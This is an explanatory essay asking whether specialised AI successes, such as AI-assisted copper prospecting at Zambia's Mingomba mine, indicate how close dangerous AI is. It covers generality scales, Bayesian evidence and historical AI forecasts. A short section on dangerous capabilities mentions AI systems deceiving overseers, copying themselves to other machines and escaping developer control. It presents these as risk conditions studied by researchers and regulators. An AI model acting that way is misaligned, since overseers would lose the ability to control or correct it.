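# Do specialised AI systems show how close dangerous AI is?

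## What the question means and what would count as evidence

Specialised AI systems are computer programs built and trained for one kind of work, such as playing Go, predicting the shape of a protein or estimating where ore is likely to be. Some do their work better than any person can. Someone could conclude from these successes either that dangerous AI must be getting close or that AI is just a set of useful tools that nobody needs to worry about.

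Work began in 2026 on the Mingomba copper mine in Zambia, a $2.3 billion project. According to Semafor's *AI-driven copper mine in Zambia breaks ground* (2026), KoBold, the Silicon Valley company that will run the mine, used AI to help find a previously unknown body of concentrated copper ore more than a mile underground. A layperson might fairly ask whether a program that can do terrible harm is far behind. The answer depends on what sort of program found the copper, what sort of harm the person has in mind, what "far behind" means, and how much one success should change anyone's opinion.

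### How the programs learn

Most software follows instructions that a programmer has written. For a machine-learning model, developers instead supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit them. The dominant method today is deep learning, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains for non-specialists. The model is a network of simple units in layers, and each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. At the start of training, the weights produce useless answers. The procedure feeds in an example, compares the model's answer with the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on that example. It repeats this, often many millions of times. In a model that sorts photographs, the first layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine those into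 faces or objects, without anyone having to write down what a face looks like.

An ore-finding model takes geological measurements, where the photograph model takes pixels, and returns a score for a patch of ground. It cannot summarise a contract, because it has no way to receive the request or output a summary.

Developers build a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, using the same basic procedure but far broader material. They first train it on an enormous collection of text, and often pictures and sound. They then refine it by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and connect it to other software such as a web browser. The finished system can summarise the contract, write a program and plan a trip without retraining between tasks.

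A specialised AI system, which researchers often call "narrow", is one built and trained for one kind of task. It cannot do unrelated tasks unless someone rebuilds or retrains it. A general-purpose system can do many unrelated tasks without retraining, and today it usually has a large language model at its core. The two kinds share a lot of mathematics, which is partly why people take news about one as news about the other.

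### Breadth comes in degrees

Real systems do not fall neatly into two bins. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rated them on two separate scales. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.) One scale is performance, how well a system does beside people, and above the lowest level the comparison is with people who have the relevant skill. The other is generality, the range of tasks on which the system reaches that standard. Some of their ratings, which date from September 2023:

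| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none |
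| Superhuman: better than every person | AlphaFold (protein structure), Stockfish (chess) | none |

The narrow column has an entry at every level, while the general column stops at the lowest, "emerging". Deep Blue reached the top percentile of human skill when it beat the world chess champion in 1997, at least a quarter of a century before any general system got past "emerging". The general column is now out of date. By late 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, leading general-purpose systems matched or beat human experts on standardised tests in a growing range of subjects, while still failing at some simple tasks. This unevenness affects their ratings, because a general system's level depends on its performance on most tasks, not on its best ones. So the ChatGPT of 2023 was rated only "emerging", even though it wrote short essays competently.

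Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count towards generality and what share of them a system must master, and they offered only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead treated generality as a matter of degree, on a scale from zero (no ability in any domain) to five (the entire suite of human cognitive tasks). They put AlphaGo at one, for systems that master a single speciality, and ChatGPT-3.5 at three, for systems that work across several different domains. The review *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that Morris and colleagues' scheme sets a minimum standard of performance across tasks, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's looks at how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

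AlphaFold is hard to classify. Morris and colleagues call it narrow because it performs a single task, predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. Bengio and colleagues count a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to other problems, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules bind to them. Either choice is defensible, but AlphaFold 3 is still specialised on the definition above, since all of those problems concern molecules. Regulators face the same difficulty. The European Union's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models say that weather modelling probably falls outside the category, but they leave the deciding phrase, "significant generality", undefined, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).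 An ore-finding system is easier to classify because its task is clearly specialised.

### What counts as dangerous

Worries about dangerous advanced AI concern mass harm, rather than the ordinary harm AI can do through such things as bad advice or convincing scams. A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to mass harm.

People might misuse such an ability, for example by getting an AI system's help with a weapon or an attack on computer networks. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

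Mass harm could also come through loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only by accepting extreme losses, or not at all. Bengio and colleagues think three conditions would have to hold together. The system would need sufficient abilities, such as deceiving its overseers, carrying out long plans and copying itself to other machines. It would need a propensity to use them against human intentions. People would also have to deploy it where it had enough access to do damage. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. In the same survey, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the day fell short of the necessary abilities, but their evidence stops in December 2025, and newer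 models have since replaced the ones they describe.

California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets the threshold for a catastrophe at a single incident that kills or badly hurts more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property (summarised in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists the incidents that count: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out autonomously; and the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

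The claim that dangerous AI is close could be true of misuse and false of loss of control, because the two need not become possible at the same time. Morris and colleagues expected the risks from narrow systems and the weaker general ones to come mostly from what people do with them. They expected many of the most extreme risks to emerge only at their top two levels of general AI.

### Three meanings of "close"

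"Close" can mean a short time away, little research left to do, or a small gap on a test. People switch between these meanings without noticing.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from an American policy institute, contains two of them. The first is a claim about time: it reports an industry consensus that AGI would arrive "by 2030, or sooner". The second is about how much research remains. It cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up the approaches of the day was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. On this view, researchers still had to invent a new approach, which could take three months or thirty years. The commentary concluded, partly because of such doubts, that plenty of time remained, but that conclusion also requires an assumption about how quickly researchers will make the invention. Both claims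 date from 2025 or earlier, and both concern general intelligence, although a system might become dangerous before it is fully general.

A gap on a test is easier to define. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an AI system tasks it has not seen before for each of ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks, and the results would show what percentage of them the system beats on each faculty. A system could beat nearly everyone at reasoning but score below most people at learning. This would measure how far the system is from human ability across all ten faculties, but measuring how close it is to being dangerous would require different tasks, such as ones related to weapons or evading oversight.

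An event can change one kind of proximity without changing the others. Semafor notes that data centre construction is driving up the demand for copper. A large new mine at Mingomba might let companies build data centres slightly sooner, and so bring every sort of advanced AI slightly nearer in time. But the copper wouldn't solve any research problem or change any model's test scores. A better training method immediately reduces the research left to do, but doesn't change any scores until somebody trains a model with it. A test gap can also close without a model becoming more capable, if its training data happened to contain the test questions, which is why Burnell and colleagues want private test sets.

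### How much one observation should count

Suppose that someone has made the question precise: will AI systems capable of a catastrophe, by California's measure, exist within five years? Call a yes "near". An observation supports "near" to the extent that it is more probable if "near" is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | near) ÷ P(observation | not near)

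The upright bar means "given that". A ratio above 1 is evidence for "near", and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation is not evidence either way, however impressive it is. By Bayes' rule, someone who states their opinion as odds can update it by multiplying those odds by the ratio.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that dangerous systems are near. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, that means dangerous systems are near in 200 and not in the other 800. The person then observes something that has a probability of 0.90 if dangerous systems are near and 0.85 if they are not. The observation occurs in 180 of the 200 worlds and 680 of the 800, or 860 in total. Dangerous systems are near in 180 of those 860 worlds, so the estimate rises to about 21%. The change is small because the likelihood ratio,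 0.90 ÷ 0.85, is only about 1.06.

If the observation instead had probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, it would turn up in 120 of the 200 worlds where dangerous systems are near and 80 of the 800 where they are not. That makes 200 worlds with the observation, and dangerous systems are near in 120 of them, so the chance that they are near would be 60%. In odds, 1 to 4 multiplied by a ratio of 6 gives 6 to 4.

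The stronger evidence was the observation with the lower probability if dangerous AI is near (0.60, against 0.90 for the other). The strength of evidence also depends on how often the same thing would happen if dangerous AI were a long way off. This is easy to miss, because "if dangerous AI were close, this is just what would be happening" sounds like a good reason on its own.

A specialised success could show AI to be harmless only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that such successes were more likely in worlds where danger is distant. A ratio close to 1 gives almost no support to either conclusion. The absence of a very common observation can change the chance more than its presence does. If the first observation had not occurred, 20 of the 200 worlds and 120 of the 800 would remain, and the chance would drop from 20% to about 14%.

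People have to estimate these probabilities because they can't look them up, whether the evidence is a copper find or a direct test of whether a model can help build a weapon. Much of the disagreement over specialised systems comes from different estimates of the second probability.

### Five views

One view is that success in a single domain is weak evidence of how close dangerous AI is. Another agrees, but holds that successes in many domains together are a meaningful signal. Some people think that looking for signals overlooks the danger specialised systems can themselves pose. Others expect the danger to come from general-purpose systems, and so would watch those instead. Still others think dangerous capability could arrive suddenly, with little warning from earlier systems.

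## How machine-learning prospecting works and what it has found

Geologists have used computer programs to help search for ore since the late 1970s. Most of the specialised systems they use today either score a large area to show where a deposit is likely or choose where to drill the next hole. How much we can learn about AI from a copper find depends on how much of the finding the software did, and judging that requires some understanding of how the software works.

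### Scoring the ground

A prospectivity map scores each patch of ground for how likely it is to hold a given kind of ore deposit. To make one for copper, a team divides a region into square cells, often a few hundred metres across, and collects the same measurements for each cell. Geological maps give the type and age of the rock and the distance to the nearest fault. Instruments on aircraft pick up small variations in the Earth's magnetic field, which can reveal iron-bearing rock under the soil. Laboratories test soil and stream sediment for copper and other elements that tend to occur with it. These records differ in format and level of detail, so aligning them on one grid is a large part of the work.

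The team then marks the cells that contain known deposits as positive examples. Training adjusts the model, much as it does with photographs, until these cells score high and the others score low. The team then runs the model on every cell, including unexplored ones. Cells with a high score and no known deposit are worth visiting.

Examples that should score low are harder to confirm here than when training a model to recognise dogs in photographs. A cell without a known deposit might be barren, or it might have ore under half a kilometre of rock that nobody has drilled through. Even a failed hole rules out only the ground close to it. So the model has a few confirmed positives, no confirmed negatives, and many cells that could be either. Taghipour, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Mineral Exploration*, list this among the field's main difficulties, along with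 the extreme scarcity of positive examples.

One remedy is to train the model to estimate the chance that a cell holds a deposit people already know about, and then correct for the deposits they have missed:

P(deposit) = P(known deposit) ÷ share of all deposits already found

If explorers have found a quarter of the deposits in a region, a cell with a 5% chance of holding a known deposit has a 20% chance of holding any deposit, known or not. Nobody knows the actual share that has been found. This calculation also assumes that the known deposits are a random sample of all deposits, which is false because prospectors found the ones at the surface first. A model trained only on known deposits may become good at recognising shallow deposits when the remaining ones are deep.

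*Can AI help us find valuable minerals?* describes a different approach, used by SRI, a research institute in California. Because the United States may have only a handful of known sites for some of the most valuable minerals, SRI first trains its model on unlabelled geological data. This kind of training typically hides part of the data and adjusts the model until it can fill in the gap. The model learns general features of the ground, and the team then fine-tunes it on the few known deposits. Records of unsuccessful exploration can also help, and the exploration company Earth AI trains its algorithms on decades of Australian data that include them, according to the University of Utah's *Race to mine minerals*.

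To test the scores, a team hides some known deposits during training and checks whether the model scores them highly. The choice of deposits matters a lot. Suppose a single deposit covers twenty neighbouring cells, and the team hides ten of them at random. Each hidden cell sits beside one the model trained on, with almost the same rock, magnetism and chemistry. A model could do well on this test having learned little more than where that deposit is. A stricter test leaves an entire region out of training and checks whether the model can find the deposits there.

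### Why a model trained in one place fails in another

Models often do much worse on the stricter test. Most machine learning assumes that new cases statistically resemble the training cases. Taghipour, Bennamoun and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in geology because the patterns change from place to place. A magnetic reading that goes with copper in one mountain belt may go with worthless rock in the next. A thick layer of sand can hide a chemical trace that would be obvious on a bare hillside. The survey instruments may also differ.

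The age of the rocks can also make a method harder to apply elsewhere. *Travelling through deep time to find copper for a clean energy future*, published in The Conversation, describes how researchers used machine learning to look for places where conditions were once right for copper. They identified candidate regions from Alaska to Chile. New South Wales has similar deposits, but the rocks there are roughly 430 to 460 million years old, so applying the approach in Australia would require computer reconstructions of the Earth that go much further back than the ones used for the Americas.

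In July 2026 Taghipour, Bennamoun and colleagues still listed transfer between regions among the field's open gaps. An ore-finding model's skill may not carry over to the same metal on another continent, which is a reason for caution about treating such a model as a step towards AI that can do anything.

It is also unclear how often the maps lead to ore. *Intelligent prospector v2.0* (Mern, Corso and colleagues, 2024) calls the record of discoveries and failures from such maps "poorly documented". A good test score shows that a model can find known deposits, which is easier than finding new ones.

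### Choosing the next hole

Only drilling shows whether there is ore, and drilling a deep hole is slow and expensive. Prospectors usually drill on a regular grid. In *The Intelligent Prospector v1.0*, Mern and Caers (2023) instead treated drilling as a sequence of decisions, in which each hole's result affects where to drill next. A computer cannot check every plan, because there are more than 17 trillion ways to choose ten sites out of a hundred, even ignoring the order.

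Their program keeps a large collection of maps, each a complete picture of where the ore might be underground. At the start it treats them all as equally likely. After each measurement, it applies Bayes' rule to the whole collection, giving more weight to the maps whose predictions for that spot were close to the result. It then draws a new collection in proportion to the weights, so maps that keep predicting badly disappear.

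To choose its next action, the program picks one of the maps, simulates a series of measurements on it followed by a final decision, and records the profit or loss. In the tests, it ran 10,000 of these simulations before each choice. It could measure at a new spot, mine the deposit or abandon it. A measurement cost 0.1 units, mining cost 150, and each unit of ore earned one. Mern and Caers gave the program no separate reward for learning about the ground, so a measurement was worth its cost only if the result might change the decision about whether to mine.

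A hole that is less likely to hit ore can therefore be more useful. Suppose geologists have two hypotheses about a site and think them equally likely. At one spot, the chance of ore is 80% under both hypotheses, so drilling there wouldn't help decide between them. At another, it is 80% under the first hypothesis and 20% under the second. Hitting ore there would raise the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 80%, and missing would lower it to 20%. A company that wanted encouraging news for its investors might still prefer the first spot. Mern, Corso and colleagues say this is a real obstacle because small exploration companies raise money on promising results.

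Mern and Caers tried the program on 100 invented deposits in each of three settings. It tended to match the accuracy of a 16-point grid after only 7 to 10 measurements. With a single ore body, it made the right final decision more than 90% of the time in most set-ups. With two bodies, it wrongly abandoned about 32% of the profitable deposits, seemingly because its collection of maps had lost too many of those with two bodies. In one trial, the program settled too quickly on a single body too small to pay for a mine, and abandoned the deposit after seven measurements without detecting the second body.

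The 2024 version deals with a more basic uncertainty, which is that geologists in the Zambian Copperbelt may not know what kind of structure they are drilling into. There may be one or two grabens (blocks of crust that have dropped between faults, where the ore tends to be thicker) and one or two zones where hot fluids have enriched the rock. This gives four hypotheses, each of which allows a vast number of detailed maps. In tests on 17 invented deposits, the program needed fewer than half as many holes as a 36-hole grid to make equally accurate decisions. In one example, it finished after drilling nine holes.

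All 17 deposits had two grabens and two enriched zones. When Mern, Corso and colleagues removed the hypothesis that there were two of each, the program in one run abandoned a deposit that would have been very profitable. To detect when every hypothesis on the list is false, they added a "null" hypothesis, in which thickness and grade vary at random with no pattern in space. Geology isn't random, so this hypothesis is certainly wrong. If it nevertheless starts to predict the drilling results much better than the geologists' hypotheses do, those must be wrong too, and the geologists should think of others. Drilling where the program chose exposed a false set of hypotheses sooner than drilling on a grid did.

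Mern, Corso and colleagues wrote that, at least for now, there was "no AI that can magically invent new hypotheses". A current language model could draft some, but the drilling program only evaluates hypotheses that people enter.

Other researchers use a simpler version of the same logic. *Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data for 3D prediction* (2026), a study of a copper prospect in the Altai region, describes a method that generates a set of plausible models of the ground, simulates drilling each candidate hole in all of them, and ranks the holes by how much they should reduce uncertainty about the amount or grade of the ore.

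A drill planner is an agent in the sense that it pursues a goal over many steps and reacts to results. Jef Caers of Stanford University, who worked on both versions, writes in *The Mingomba High-Grade Copper Discovery* that the Intelligent Prospector is a general program that people could use for many planning tasks, and that the same type of AI drives cars and plays chess. The mathematics carries over to a new task, but someone still has to specify the possible states of the problem, the available actions and the value of each outcome. The drilling version can drill, commit to a mine or abandon the site, and it cannot add a fourth option.

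### PROSPECTOR and Mount Tolman

Computers were working out which observation would be most useful long before today's machine learning. In the late 1970s SRI built PROSPECTOR, an expert system, which is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists instead of learning from examples. Hart, Duda and Einaudi's paper *PROSPECTOR* (1978) explained how the program represented each type of deposit as a network of these rules.

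Under one rule, the mineral barite lying over sulphides suggests a massive sulphide deposit. Under another, rocks with crystal-shaped cavities suggest sulphides, so a report of cavities could help to trigger the barite rule. The program also had a classification of minerals, so if a geologist reported galena, it could infer that sulphides were present. Nilsson (2010), a computer scientist who worked on PROSPECTOR, explains in his history, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, how the rules handled uncertainty. For each rule, the expert supplied two likelihood ratios, one that raised the odds of the conclusion if the evidence was present and one that lowered them if it was absent.

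Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a massive sulphide deposit start at 1 to 100 and that the expert gave the barite rule factors of 20 and 0.5. If the geologist reports barite over sulphides, the odds rise to 20 to 100, a probability of about 17%. If the geologist looks and finds none, they fall to 0.5 to 100, or about 0.5%. PROSPECTOR calculated which missing piece of information would change the probability most, then asked the geologist for it. The Intelligent Prospector does something similar with drill holes.

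PROSPECTOR is known mostly for its predictions at Mount Tolman, in Washington State. On its web page for the 1978 paper, SRI credits the program with predicting a "hitherto unknown" deposit of molybdenum, a metal used in steel. But by Nilsson's account, a mining company had already found molybdenum ore there by drilling more than 200 holes, and was planning an open-pit mine. The SRI team gave PROSPECTOR maps from that exploration, along with rules that came mainly from two specialists, and the program scored the area from +5 (highly favourable) to −5 (highly unfavourable). The company then drilled more holes for its own purposes. These confirmed a large, previously unknown area of ore-grade rock that the program had predicted, as well as its predictions of barren ground. The area stayed unmined because the minerals industry was in a long slump and mining it would have lost money.

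The prediction was still a real achievement, because the program made it before the drilling, which could have proved it wrong about both the ore and the barren ground. But it was predicting an extension of a known ore body, and it had the results of over 200 drill holes to work from. PROSPECTOR did this with hand-written rules more than forty years ago. A newspaper could already have run much the same headline then as today, about a computer that found hidden ore.

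### Mingomba before and after KoBold

People had been drilling in and around Mingomba for decades before KoBold arrived, although a July 2026 story on Mining Weekly's *KoBold Metals* page describes AI as having discovered the deposit, which it calls Zambia's biggest copper deposit. Lester's *Mingomba* (2026) reports that the South African company Anglovaal ran a large drilling programme on the property in the late 1990s, and that some of its holes reached into what is now Mingomba. It also reports that between 2019 and 2021 two geologists, Jon Stacey and Elijah Mwelwa, drilled four holes more than 1,500 metres deep in what was then the Lubambe Extension. Their work led to a formal resource estimate under JORC, the Australasian code for reporting mineral deposits, and to a preliminary study of whether a mine would be profitable. According to Stacey, this work attracted KoBold and other bidders.

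KoBold committed $150 million in 2022. Mining Technology reported at the time that $115 million went to the owners of the neighbouring Lubambe mine for a majority stake, and $35 million was for exploration. So more than three-quarters of the money paid for ground that others had already shown to be valuable. The same report gives KoBold's estimate of the deposit as 247 million tonnes of ore averaging 3.64% copper. Lester gives the same figures in 2026, and adds that they are KoBold's own and do not yet meet a recognised reporting code. The figures now quoted for the size of the AI discovery therefore date from before the exploration that the deal funded.

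Caers describes how the algorithms contributed. Some of the holes near the richest ore were drilled in the 1950s. KoBold applied unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns or anomalies without using known deposits as examples, to the records of these holes and identified an area that deserved attention. Leading specialists in this type of deposit then proposed several hypotheses about the faults and the chemistry of the rock, and the team used them to make tens of thousands of three-dimensional models. The Intelligent Prospector used these models to recommend sequences of holes. After about eight months of drilling, KoBold was confident in its picture of the high-grade part, where the ore is more than 5% copper. Lester also credits KoBold's data platform, which put a century of scattered records onto a common set of coordinates.

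Semafor described the ore as previously unknown. That can hardly be true of the whole deposit, though the software may well have helped to identify its richest part. Mern, Corso and colleagues mostly say, more carefully, that their algorithm aided the "characterization" of the deposit, which means working out its shape and grade.

It is hard to say how much difference the algorithm made. Three of the 2024 paper's five authors worked for KoBold, and because the company was still planning the mine, they did not publish what the program did at Mingomba. Instead, they compared the program with grid drilling on an invented deposit with features similar to Mingomba's. An invented deposit is an easier test than a real one because its creators know what kinds of structure it can contain.

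KoBold broke ground on 29 April 2026. Lester reports that it plans to start sinking the 1,700-metre-deep shaft in early 2027 and to produce the first copper in the early 2030s.

### Earth AI in New South Wales

Earth AI gives its software a bigger part in choosing where to look. By its own account, the company began its Willow Glen project in New South Wales by using its model to analyse the whole state and pick out clusters of promising targets. It acquired the project in May 2021. People inspected the targets on site, and in December 2022 the company started drilling those with metal at the surface. After drilling six holes totalling 3,000 metres, it announced a new gold system.

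In November 2026 the company announced a larger find. According to Forbes Australia's *Earth AI strikes copper and gold where explorers gave up* (2026), the company has confirmed a system of copper, gold and platinum that runs for more than three kilometres through New South Wales. Explorers first drilled there in 1969 and dismissed the minerals as small and patchy. The company's founder, Roman Teslyuk, presented the find as an answer to sceptics who say AI turns up isolated good samples but never high-grade minerals over a large, continuous area.

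The company counts three kilometres of the system as confirmed and projects that it could extend for up to eight. Even a long system may not be worth mining, depending on how rich, thick and deep the minerals are and what it would cost to extract them.

In an earlier project with a company called Legacy Minerals, Earth AI found platinum-group metals at Fontenoy, also in New South Wales, but it was still unclear whether anyone could mine them at a profit. Mining.com's *Legacy uses AI to discover platinum in Australia* reported that one hole passed through 34 metres of rock with an average of half a gram of these metals per tonne. The best ten metres, 388 metres down the hole, had 1.2 grams per tonne, with 0.2% nickel and less than 0.1% copper. In a later announcement, the companies said the known system covered two square kilometres and that they hoped further drilling would find richer zones.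 The find was a discovery in the geological sense, because the model had led them to metal where nobody had confirmed this type of deposit before.

Teslyuk's model has marked 4,500 more places to look. The successes he describes would be stronger evidence for the model if the company also published how many of its targets it had drilled and how many of those were worthless. Even then, the hit rate would need to be compared with another, such as the rate for targets that experienced geologists had picked in the same kind of ground.

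At Mount Tolman, at Mingomba and on Earth AI's new ground, the software was used where people had already drilled. This is partly because mineral companies prefer to look where there are signs of metal. It is also because the programs can do little without data, and most data about deep rock comes from drill holes.

### Where language models come in

Much of what earlier explorers learned is in old reports and maps that ore-finding models can't use in their current form. Companies want this material. In March 2026, Reuters reported a dispute between KoBold and Belgium's AfricaMuseum over who should digitise colonial-era maps of what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo.

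General-purpose language models are useful in prospecting. The US Geological Survey can take up to two years to assess the country's prospects for a single mineral. CriticalMAAS, a programme it runs with DARPA, the US military's research agency, set out to automate much of this work. SRI, one of the participants, used language models to read historical mining reports, label locations in a standard way and classify each deposit by type. Geologists' vocabulary has changed over the decades, and a language model can often recognise that an old term and a new one mean the same thing, which a search for exact words would miss.

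SRI says that AI tools cut the two-year process to two and a half days at a hackathon, and that Survey geologists now use its platform. The time saved doesn't show that the faster assessments predict where the minerals are any better. Testing that will take years of drilling.

SRI's platform uses a language model to read the documents and a separate specialised model to make the prospectivity map. The language model's reading ability comes from its broad training, not from geology. So AI prospecting may improve because general-purpose systems have improved, and a better prospecting tool is an indirect sign of that. For now, the language models mostly help to prepare the data. Taghipour, Bennamoun and colleagues listed AI agents that support exploration decisions as another research gap.

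### How much of a find belongs to the software

Nobody can measure how much the software contributed at Mingomba, because nobody drilled the same ground both with and without the planner. But if the planner saved as large a proportion of the holes there as it did in the tests on invented deposits, KoBold reached its answer with fewer than half the holes a grid would have needed. At such depths, that would save a lot of time and money. A grid would probably have led to the same copper eventually, though, since earlier owners had already drilled into the deposit and estimated its size.

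A percentage might not mean much anyway, because the contributions depend on each other. The pattern-finding software needed data from the old drill holes. The planner needed models based on the geologists' hypotheses, and in the tests a planner that lacked the right hypothesis abandoned a profitable deposit. The planner's recommendations would also have been useless if KoBold had not paid for the rigs to act on them.

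The software probably contributed more to Earth AI's projects, where a model searched an entire state and people then checked the places it picked. But the company trained it on decades of other people's records, and had to drill to find out which of the model's suggestions were right.

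## The view that success in one domain says little about danger

Even if the software deserved all the credit for the copper at Mingomba, many AI researchers would still say that the find is almost no evidence of how close dangerous AI is. They reject the idea that AI develops along a single path, with ore-finding at an early stage and a dangerous general system at a later one.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

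The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) attacked that picture in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation when the field was about ten years old. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an anthology of AI research, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first person to climb a tree could claim "tangible progress toward flight to the moon". The climber does get measurably closer to the moon, but climbing stops working at the top of the tree, and getting better at it doesn't teach anyone how to build a rocket.

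Dreyfus thought AI was in this position because intelligent activities differ in kind. Some, such as noughts and crosses or simple logic, have rules that spell everything out, and a computer can do them by following the rules or checking every possibility. Chess also has exact rules, but far too many possible continuations to check. Ordinary language is harder still, because the meaning of a sentence depends on a context that nobody has written down. He argued that researchers had done well at the first kind of task and wrongly took this as a sign that they would soon manage chess and language.

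He compared them to alchemists, who had some early successes and kept trying to turn lead into gold. He noted that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only after they had given up alchemy and worked at the level of the atomic nucleus. His argument is about whether a particular method leads to the goal, so we can't use it to estimate how soon a different method might get there.

Dreyfus later called the mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had seen it in machine translation. Researchers there solved a large number of problems in the first year or so, and many felt that a working system was close. But they had solved the easy problems, and the few that remained were very hard. By 1965, American government agencies had spent about $16 million on translation research and had learned mainly that language was more complicated than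 expected.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) updated the argument. The first of the four fallacies she describes is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. When a machine does something amazing in one area, she writes, people "often assume the field is that much further along toward general AI". Her examples of systems promoted as steps of this kind are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the main obstacle is common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing, such as a geologist's knowledge that a drilling crew can't park a rig in a lake.

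### How developers can buy a skill

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) how a machine can be extremely good at something while having hardly any general ability. He thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how skilled it is at a particular task.

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably have used the same ability to learn many other things. We can't infer the same about a program that plays well, because its developers have two ways to give it the skill without giving it a general ability to learn.

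Developers can design by hand how a system approaches its task. Deep Blue's engineers decided how it should search through possible moves, so the thinking that made it good at chess was largely theirs. Chollet says such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

Developers can also use more data. Chollet's example is a program that is little more than a lookup table. Its developers record a huge number of situations in a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and makes the move stored there. The more situations the developers add, the better it plays. With enough of them it could beat anyone, but it would be no better at learning a second game than when the table was nearly empty.

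Suppose two programs can each recognise copper minerals in photographs with 95% accuracy, but one needed ten million labelled photographs to learn this and the other needed fifty. Both would get the same mark on a test of that skill. If a company wants to look for nickel next and has only fifty photographs, though, the second program is a much better choice. Chollet would call it the more intelligent of the two, provided its developers had not built in the answers. The Decoder reports that he has also compared skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

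A real case from his paper is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, it took people who weren't champions only days to find reliable ways to win.

Ore-finding software gets its skill in both of these ways. The drill planner depends on hypotheses that geologists wrote for it, and the mapping models depend on decades of survey and drilling records. They show what Chollet calls local generalisation, the ability to handle new cases of a familiar kind, and they often fail even at that when applied to a different region.

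Chollet goes further and says that mastering a task with unlimited data or hand-built knowledge "does not bring us any closer to broad AI or general AI". This is too strong, because work on one task can produce hardware or training methods that help with others. But the skill itself is still poor evidence of generality, which is enough for the argument here.

### Milestones that people misread

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus reported that the program Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw played "poor but legal chess", and that a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in October 1960. Simon had meanwhile announced that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was needed for a computer to prove an important theorem and compose serious music. By 1965, Dreyfus could find no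 program that played chess even at an amateur level.

Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so Simon's date was thirty years too early. But researchers had also been wrong about what a victory would mean. Newell wrote in 1973 that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. People do use these abilities to play chess, and many researchers assumed that a machine would need them too. Deep Blue won without most of them, by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Chollet writes that its builders learned how to make a chess-playing program, and that neither the program nor the knowledge carried over to anything except similar board games.

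The boom of the 1980s was in expert systems, rule-based programs such as PROSPECTOR. Companies adopted them, Japan invested heavily in its Fifth Generation project to build computers with ambitious AI abilities at their core, and the United States responded with a large programme of its own. Mitchell recounts that by the end of the decade none of this had lived up to its promises. The programs often failed on cases the experts hadn't anticipated, because experts rely on background knowledge they don't know they are using and so never put into the rules. Funding collapsed, and when Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised not to use the words "artificial intelligence" in job applications.

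The best-known recent case is from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and later a Nobel laureate, said that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, although he added that it might take ten. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, that they are in short supply, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about analysing images.

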